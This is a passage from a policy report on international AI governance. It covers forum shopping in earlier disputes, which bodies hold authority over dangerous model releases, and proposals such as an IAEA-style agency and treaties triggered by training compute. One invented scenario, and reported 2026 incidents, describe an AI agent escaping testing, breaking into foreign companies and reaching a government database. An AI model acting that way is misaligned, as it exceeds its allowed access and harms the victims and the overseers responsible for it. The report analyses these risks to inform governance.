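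Indonesia had gained a fairer system for itself and many other countries. But it had taken a risk, because for a period scientists had far fewer samples from the country with the most deaths. If the virus had begun to spread easily there, they might have noticed late and started work on the wrong vaccine. H5N1 did not cause a pandemic in those years, but that was partly luck.

### Genetically modified crops at the WTO

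In January 2000 governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty that lets a country refuse imports of living modified organisms, such as seeds, even when the scientific evidence about their risks is incomplete. Morse and Keohane describe it as a challenge to the WTO by developing countries that wanted more freedom to regulate these products. The EU also strongly supported it.

The protocol's negotiators knew that it might conflict with WTO law. Raustiala and Victor describe "a massive bargaining effort" over a savings clause, a provision that sets out how one treaty relates to others. According to the resulting preamble, the protocol does not change states' rights under existing agreements, but it is not subordinate to those agreements either.

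In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO that the EU had stopped approving genetically modified crops. All three exported such crops, and none had ratified the protocol. The WTO suited them because its rules require food-safety measures to be based on scientific evidence and because the EU could not refuse to appear. Busch's theory suggests that a ruling could also discourage every other WTO member from copying the EU.

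The EU asked the panel to interpret WTO law in light of the protocol. In *EC–Biotech* (2006), the panel decided it did not have to, because it was obliged to consider only treaties that bound every WTO member. It found that the EU had caused undue delay between 1999 and 2003 but did not decide whether the crops were safe.

The exporters won the case but gained less than they had hoped, because the EU had already resumed approvals in 2004 and several European countries kept their own bans. The ruling may matter more for AI. If most of the world signed a treaty on dangerous models and the United States stayed out, a panel that followed *EC–Biotech* could ignore the treaty when judging a ban on an American model. The WTO's Appellate Body has since been more cautious on this point, and panels do not have to follow earlier panels, so a government could still ask for a different ruling.

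### The same choices over AI

Governments have already moved AI negotiations from one forum to another. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, recount that Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. The United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, and the talks moved to the OECD. They led to the Global Partnership on AI, launched in 2020, which its founders limited to countries that shared their democratic values.

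The ITU dispute of 2026 more closely resembles the one in Dubai. The United States argued in 2012 that the ITU was the wrong place to deal with network security, and before the Doha conference it proposed keeping the agency out of AI governance. Two days before the conference opened, a group of African countries proposed changing how the ITU reviews its telecommunication regulations, the treaty that had divided members in Dubai. The proposal did not deal with AI models, and CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* notes that it would not itself have changed how anyone manages the internet.

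The Doha conference ended with less conflict than the one in Dubai. About 88% of attending states signed the final texts in Doha, compared with 62% of states with voting rights in Dubai. But the AI commitments in Doha were much easier to accept because they put no new limits on companies.

The World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in July 2026 under China's leadership, looks like competitive regime creation. Before the signing, Guey and colleagues considered whether it would compete with Western bodies, complement the UN, or help developing countries agree on common positions to take elsewhere. They thought the last fitted best and called it "a caucus with an address". They also predicted that most members would come from countries outside the Western-led bodies and that few would belong to the Global Partnership. The known signatories broadly fit this prediction, although Brazil belongs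 to both organizations.

Morse and Keohane's definition requires a challenger's rules to conflict with those of the existing institution or change them significantly. None of the new organisation's known functions meets this test for model releases, because no other worldwide body has binding rules on them. The organisation competes for members and influence, but little international authority over releases exists so far.

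The crop exporters could win a ruling on biotechnology, and Russia could win a cybercrime treaty, but a government that takes a dangerous model to the UN panel, the ITU or the new organisation can get at most a report or a recommendation. This difference is the main weakness of the comparison. A government that wants no controls may benefit from having many such bodies, because each can wait for another to act.

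Companies can choose a favourable forum too. Cihon and colleagues noticed that leading AI firms had joined an OECD expert group but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority. In 2026 three American developers went further and planned their own standards authority.

The earlier disputes also took far longer than a model release:

| Dispute | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunication regulations | ITU decides on a review, 2006 | Treaty signed in Dubai, December 2012 | About 6 years |
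| UN cyber groups | Rival resolutions, December 2018 | Agreement on one mechanism, July 2025 | 6 years 7 months |
| Cybercrime treaty | Russia's draft, October 2017 | Adoption, December 2024 | 7 years 2 months |
| Bird flu papers | US board's first advice, December 2011 | Second paper published, June 2012 | 6 months |
| Flu samples | Indonesia's refusal, early 2007 | WHO framework, May 2011 | Over 4 years |
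| Modified crops | WTO complaint, May 2003 | Ruling adopted, November 2006 | 3 years 6 months |

At Anthropic's recent pace, all but one of these disputes would have lasted at least three model generations. Advisers had time to consider the flu papers only because two journals were willing to hold them. A developer that wants to publish weights does not need a journal, and if a hosting site agreed to wait for a review, the developer could upload the file somewhere else.

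### One central body or many?

A single organisation for AI would leave governments with fewer forums to choose from. Cihon and colleagues compare the arguments for and against one, using the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. They define centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade governance is mostly concentrated in the WTO, while environmental governance is spread across hundreds of treaties.

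A central body can prevent rules from working against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to replace chemicals that damage it with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase these down until 2016. A central body also makes it cheaper to take part, since a small country or a charity may be able to send someone to one meeting on AI but not to ten.

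But large organisations are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts averaging 26%. The trade round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months. A central body is also an easier target for lobbyists, and it may have to weaken its rules to persuade powerful states to join. Cihon and colleagues expect this problem to be severe for AI, since a few states have most of the technology and the most reason to avoid strict rules. They think a badly designed organisation could be worse than none because it would stand in the way of a better one.

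They also defend forum shopping, within limits. When talks on landmines stalled in the 1990s, campaigners and sympathetic governments left the existing arms-control forum and negotiated a ban elsewhere. The major military powers stayed out, but most countries joined. Separate bodies can also try different approaches and learn from each other.

A second forum can also correct a powerful one. The UN Security Council had made only minor changes to its terrorism listing procedures before the EU's highest court struck down the freeze on Yassin Abdullah Kadi's assets. After the ruling, the Council appointed an ombudsperson to review removal requests from people on the list. Morse and Keohane count 26 people removed through this process by 2013 and three requests refused.

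The disputes over cyber policy and biotechnology partly support this defence. Indonesia got a better system by rejecting the existing one, and the two UN cyber groups eventually produced a single forum that both sides could accept. In Dubai the fallback produced little except a second version of the same treaty. The value of a fallback also depends on who uses it. Cihon and colleagues observe that the United States has led most successful attempts to move an issue to another forum, because a state needs power to bring others with it. In AI, the United States and China have that power, and their companies also build most of the models that other countries may want to restrict.

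The defence works best where governments have years to develop a rule and can revise it afterwards. It works much less well for open weights, because a developer can publish them while several bodies are still debating, and publication cannot be reversed. For a single release, whether someone can block it in time matters more than how many bodies can give an opinion.

A central organisation would not automatically provide that either. If the United States and China refused to give it power over their companies, it would have the same problem as the bodies it replaced, and governments would have spent years setting it up. Cihon and colleagues recommended watching whether the existing bodies began to fill gaps on their own. In 2020 they named AI-enabled cyberwarfare and human-level AI as two areas without clear international law. As of December 2026, neither had a worldwide binding rule of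 its own.

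## Three releases put through the test, and how the gaps could be closed

No binding worldwide rule covers dangerous releases, so the possible responses depend on who built the model, how people access it and where the harm happens. Three invented cases show how far existing bodies could go in early December 2026. Each involves a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, enough for the EU's strictest duties to apply.

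### An American company publishes weights that help with a pathogen

Suppose an American company is about to post a model's weights on a public website. In the company's tests, novices with the model got much further towards making a dangerous virus than novices with only the internet. The company wants vaccine researchers to use the model, and it sells other products in Europe.

Several bodies cover the subject, but most fail on another of the five questions. WHO can only advise, and the United States has left it. The Biological Weapons Convention obliges the American government to prevent private actors from making biological weapons but lets it choose how. Only the European Commission can instruct the company directly.

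- **Demand information:** the Commission could ask for the test results and the weights.
- **Prevent the release:** only the Security Council clearly has this power, and the United States could veto its order. The Commission could try an interim order, but it would need evidence that the company had probably already broken the AI Act.
- **Order withdrawal:** the Commission could do so for the EU market, though not for copies that people had already downloaded.
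- **Only advise:** WHO, the UN's scientific panel, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention and the standards organisations.

The American government would probably prefer to discuss the case at the Biological Weapons Convention, where it could block any decision and no inspectors could examine the model. The company might try to avoid the Commission with a licence that forbids use in the EU. A government that wanted the weights kept private would do best to go to the Commission, but it would have to act before the company posted them.

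### A Chinese company sells access to a model that exploits software flaws

Suppose a Chinese company sells API access to a model that finds software flaws and writes code to exploit them. It advertises the service to security teams, but criminals also buy accounts. The weights stay on servers in China.

This form of release would be easier to regulate, because the company can cut off a whole region within minutes. But the company is based in China, which makes the case harder. China is not a party to the Budapest Convention, the UN cybercrime treaty it signed has not taken effect, and its draft export controls do not cover use through an API.

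- **Demand information:** the Commission could, if the company sells to Europeans. Foreign police would need China's help.
- **Prevent the sale:** the Security Council could order this in law, but China could veto the order.
- **Order withdrawal:** the Commission could do so for the EU. Other governments could block the service on their own networks, as the ITU Constitution allows.
- **Only advise:** the ITU, the Global Mechanism and the standards organisations.

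If the Commission ordered the model off the market, China could challenge the order at the WTO, and the EU could not block the ruling. The EU's defence would be weak if an equally capable American model stayed on sale, so China would probably prefer the WTO. In September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that countries should be free to choose AI technology as they see fit, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). A country could cite the same principle to refuse this model.

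### An unreleased model attacks companies abroad

Finally, suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model, and an agent running on the model reaches the internet and breaks into companies in Germany, Japan and Australia. This resembles the incidents of summer 2026, which affected more than just companies. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

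- **Demand information:** the Commission could, if the developer sells other advanced models in the EU. Police in all three countries could also ask the United States to preserve the developer's records, because all four states are parties to the Budapest Convention.
- **Stop the testing:** only the Security Council could order this, and the United States could veto the order.
- **Order withdrawal:** there is nothing on the market to withdraw. The Commission could restrict the model later if the company released it without fixing the problem.
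- **Only advise:** the UN's scientific panel and the Global Mechanism.

The same agent attacked both companies, but the German one has better protection than the Australian one because only Germany has a regulator with some power over the developer. That power is disputed while the model remains unreleased.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The channel might keep either government from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but it would not help Germany, Japan or Australia.

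The developer would probably rather deal with the police than with the Commission, because prosecutors must prove that somebody intended the break-in, while the Commission can fine the developer for negligence.

### Where authority exists and where it is missing

In the table below, "authority" means a body can already make binding decisions about a model because of the hazard. "Partial" means that binding rules cover part of the problem, such as misuse of the model, or that lawyers dispute the body's power. "None" includes bodies that can only study or advise, and treaties not yet in force.

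| Body | Weapons | Hacking | Loss of control | Spread of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Authority | Authority | Authority | Authority |
| UN panel and Dialogue on AI | None | None | None | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Partial | None | None | None |
| OPCW | Partial | None | None | None |
| WHO | None | None | None | None |
| IAEA | Partial | None | None | None |
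| ITU | None | None | None | None |
| Cybercrime treaties | None | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Global Mechanism | None | None | None | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | None | None | None | None |
| Council of Europe AI convention | None | None | None | None |
| OECD, G7 and UNESCO | None | None | None | None |
| European Commission | Authority | Authority | Partial | Partial |
| WTO | None | None | None | None |
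| Wassenaar Arrangement and Australia Group | None | None | None | None |
| Standards organisations | None | None | None | None |

Of the 64 cells, 6 show authority, 8 partial authority and 50 none. Four of the six belong to the Security Council, where the United States or China could veto any order about its own companies. The other two belong to the European Commission, whose orders apply only to the EU market.

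Some of these marks are debatable. WHO's members must report outbreaks and the ITU's members must protect telecommunication networks, so a more generous reader might mark each body as having partial authority over one hazard. The Council of Europe's convention could also move up to "partial" once it takes effect. None of these changes would give anyone a new power to stop a release.

The cybercrime treaties get a "partial" for the spread of weights because the Budapest Convention covers the theft of weights and the sale of models adapted for crime, but not a developer publishing its own general-purpose model.

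International bodies overlap most on weapons, where five have at least partial authority. If a model helped someone make ricin, both the OPCW and the Biological Weapons Convention could apply. Only the OPCW has inspectors, so a government that suspected a violation would prefer it, while the accused government would prefer the convention.

### Closing the gaps one at a time

The most serious gap is that no worldwide rule requires testing before a company publishes a model's weights. For pathogens, the easiest remedy is a shared interpretation of the Biological Weapons Convention, such as a declaration by its 2027 review conference that governments must test high-risk models. No parliament would have to ratify the declaration, but a single government could block it, and nobody would check whether governments complied.

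A protocol, an additional treaty attached to an existing one, could set up a testing body or give inspectors access to developers. But it would bind only the states that ratified it, so a protocol without the United States and China would miss most of the leading developers. The last attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed in 2001.

The Security Council could pass a short resolution, modelled on Resolution 1540, that requires every government to test advanced models for help with biological weapons and to require a licence to publish any that provide it. Any permanent member could veto the resolution. At the Council's September meeting, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed systems that would let states verify that others are keeping their commitments, according to Xinhua. Such systems could make a veto less likely, because the United States and China would each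 have more reason to accept limits if it could see the other complying.

Online hacking services are harder to regulate because defenders need the same abilities. The Budapest Convention's committee can issue guidance, but it can't remove the requirement that a tool be "primarily" designed for crime. A protocol could require companies that sell access to advanced hacking models to check who their customers are and keep records. The UN cybercrime convention would be a better place for such a protocol because China has signed it. But its members can't consider a protocol until 60 states have joined, 20 more than the convention needs to take effect.

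When an agent escapes during testing, the most urgent need is to warn the victims. Xinhua reports that Yoshua Bengio asked the Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Amodei wanted states to be notified of incidents that matter to global security, and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did.

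The treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents is an encouraging precedent. Governments adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and it took effect that October. They could move quickly partly because the treaty required them to report accidents but not to give up any reactors. A similar treaty on AI could oblige the United States to warn Australia as well as Germany, although it would not prevent the escape.

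No legal reform can recall weights that people have already copied, so the only complete remedy is to act before publication.

### How hard it is to amend a charter

Governments could also rewrite an organisation's founding text, for example by giving WHO the power to vet biological models. The four most relevant texts set these thresholds:

| Founding text | Vote needed | Ratifications or acceptances needed | Whom the amendment binds |
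|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, Article 108 | Two-thirds of the General Assembly's members | Two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council | All members |
| WHO Constitution, Article 73 | Two-thirds of the World Health Assembly | Two-thirds of members | All members |
| IAEA Statute, Article XVIII | Two-thirds of those present and voting at the General Conference, after the Board of Governors has commented | Two-thirds of members | All members |
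| ITU Constitution, Article 55 | Two-thirds of the delegations accredited to the plenipotentiary conference with the right to vote | No minimum | Only members that accept it |

At least 129 of the UN's 193 members (two-thirds) would have to ratify an amendment to the United Nations Charter, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. An amendment would therefore be harder to achieve than a Security Council resolution and would take longer.

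The Charter amendments that enlarged the Security Council from 11 members to 15 passed in December 1963 and took effect 20 months later, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*. WHO has taken longer to amend its Constitution. Its members agreed in May 1998 to add two seats to its executive board, but the change did not take effect until September 2005, United Nations treaty records show. A 1978 amendment concerning the Constitution's Arabic text was still not in force in May 2025, with 112 of the 130 acceptances it needed, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to article 74 of the Constitution of the World Health Organization*.

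These were fairly modest changes, and a power to vet commercial software would be much more controversial. An amended WHO Constitution would not bind the United States, which is no longer a member. The United States and China could also decline to be bound by an amendment to the ITU Constitution.

### An AI agency modelled on the IAEA

The founders of a new body could write the powers they wanted into its treaty. Many of the proposals that *International AI Institutions* reviews are for bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In one, by OpenAI's Sam Altman and colleagues, an international authority could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict how widely companies deploy the systems.

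Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains how states could build such an agency gradually. Governments would start by regulating their own developers. They might eventually require approval before the largest training runs, followed by "release gates", where a regulator decides from test results whether a company may deploy a model. An international agency would monitor these national systems, and only countries whose systems it had certified could import the most advanced chips.

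Belfield argues that chips would give the agency leverage because few companies make them. Many steps of the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each sensitive item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru (in Russian) that he thought an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control. He is right about finished models, which anyone can copy onto a hard drive. But training a leading model takes enormous data centres that inspectors can find. Such an agency would have to act during training or before release, and could do little about weights that were already public.

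Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need to concentrate chips. He also thinks these institutions could take decades to build. *International AI Institutions* cites doubts about whether such bodies could update their standards fast enough or persuade states to take part.

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, along with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. An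 agency founded by these signatories would have authority over very few of the leading developers. Britain separately plans to seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the G20 in 2027, according to ABC News.

### A treaty triggered by training compute

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would apply once a model's training passed a set amount of computation. National AI safety institutes would audit the model and the developer's security and management. The institutes, working as an international network, could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable, a power their present network lacks.

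This treaty would deal with escapes better than a rule that takes effect at release, because auditors could examine a company's test environment while the model was still in training. It would also cover the American company's weights before publication.

The main difficulty is choosing the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues compare earlier proposals, which range from 10^21 operations to 10^25, a ten-thousandfold difference. By the usual estimate, a small model with 1 billion active parameters would reach the lowest threshold after training on about 167 billion tokens:

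6 × (1 × 10^9) × (167 × 10^9) ≈ 10^21 operations

Belfield estimates that training GPT-2, a 2019 model, took about 2 × 10^21 operations and that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25. The lowest threshold would therefore have covered GPT-2, and covering it is hard to justify on safety grounds. At the other extreme, a threshold of 10^25 would probably miss specialised biological models that use much less computation. One proposal would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 operations, only slightly more than GPT-4 used.

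Any threshold would need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. Some researchers suggest reviewing it every couple of months, which would be difficult for a treaty body whose members meet once a year.

Auditors would also have to decide what a test result means. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which says that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. They also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model which fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Righetti suggests tests that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a bioweapon with a model's help.

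The trial with 153 novices was a harmless version of that idea, and its unclear result shows why the burden of proof matters. The result would not justify a pause if regulators had to prove danger, nor a release if developers had to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as two other researchers want. A treaty that did not assign the burden of proof would probably postpone the argument until the first audit.

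### A UN unit to evaluate models

Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, proposes a more modest start in his PassBlue essay. The UN would build a small evaluation unit from existing resources, such as its International Computing Centre, and invite developers to give the unit the same voluntary access they give the British and American institutes. Accascina asks why those two countries should have this assurance when the other 191 UN members do not.

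The unit could probably begin work without a new treaty, because the International Court of Justice's presumption in favour of UN actions would cover it. Accascina thinks developers might cooperate because one trusted evaluation could reassure many governments, sparing companies a separate deal with each. In September, Secretary-General António Guterres requested an AI risk framework with independent oversight, Xinhua reports in *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The unit could also support that framework.

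But a voluntary testing unit could not have stopped any of the three invented releases. The American company could refuse to hand over its weights, or could publish them after a bad test result. The unit would be most useful to governments that cannot test models themselves, which could use its findings to decide whether to block a service or warn their hospitals.

Accascina concedes that neither the United States nor China seems eager to open its laboratories, but he argues that nuclear oversight looked equally unlikely in 1953, and the IAEA existed by 1957. The comparison is more encouraging about founding an agency than about giving it power, because most of today's nuclear inspections rest on a treaty that governments did not conclude until 1968.

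### The case for leaving authority with national governments

The United States rejects most of these plans. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country would encourage AI, "not rein it in", Xinhua reports. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about controlling AI were no reason to constrain it with a new global structure, according to ABC News. Russia, which also prefers national controls, wanted governments to conduct any international dialogue by consensus, 尚 and 谭 report.

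Even people who favour regulation have good reasons to support national control. National governments already have courts, police and power over the companies on their territory. The American order to Anthropic took effect within hours, while even the fastest international options would probably take weeks or months. Governments can also keep dangerous test results secret more easily than an organisation with staff from many countries can.

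Voters can remove a national government but not an international agency. Altman told the Security Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He wanted accountable governments to shape those decisions, but said this would require international cooperation.

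*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, shows what one government could do alone. Federal agencies would have six months to publish hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the safeguards required at each level. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, much as federal examiners do at large banks. This system could cover the American companies that published the weights and lost control of the agent, but would not apply to the Chinese hacking service.

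The main objection to national control is that people in other countries bear some of the risk but have no vote. A government may also tolerate a dangerous release because it fears falling behind a rival. Scholefield and colleagues note that such competition is one reason researchers want international agreements. Countries that import models can partly protect themselves by testing them and blocking services, and French President Emmanuel Macron wants every region to be able to examine the systems it uses. Neither testing nor blocking would protect them from a pathogen made elsewhere with downloaded weights.

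*International AI Institutions* describes a compromise proposed by Trager and colleagues. Each government would keep its own regulator, which would reduce the risk of trade secrets leaking to foreign inspectors. An international organisation would certify that the national rules met a common standard, and its members would restrict trade with countries that did not qualify. This would put pressure on a government that refused to regulate its developers, but members would have to defend the restrictions at the WTO and risk their trade with the United States or China.
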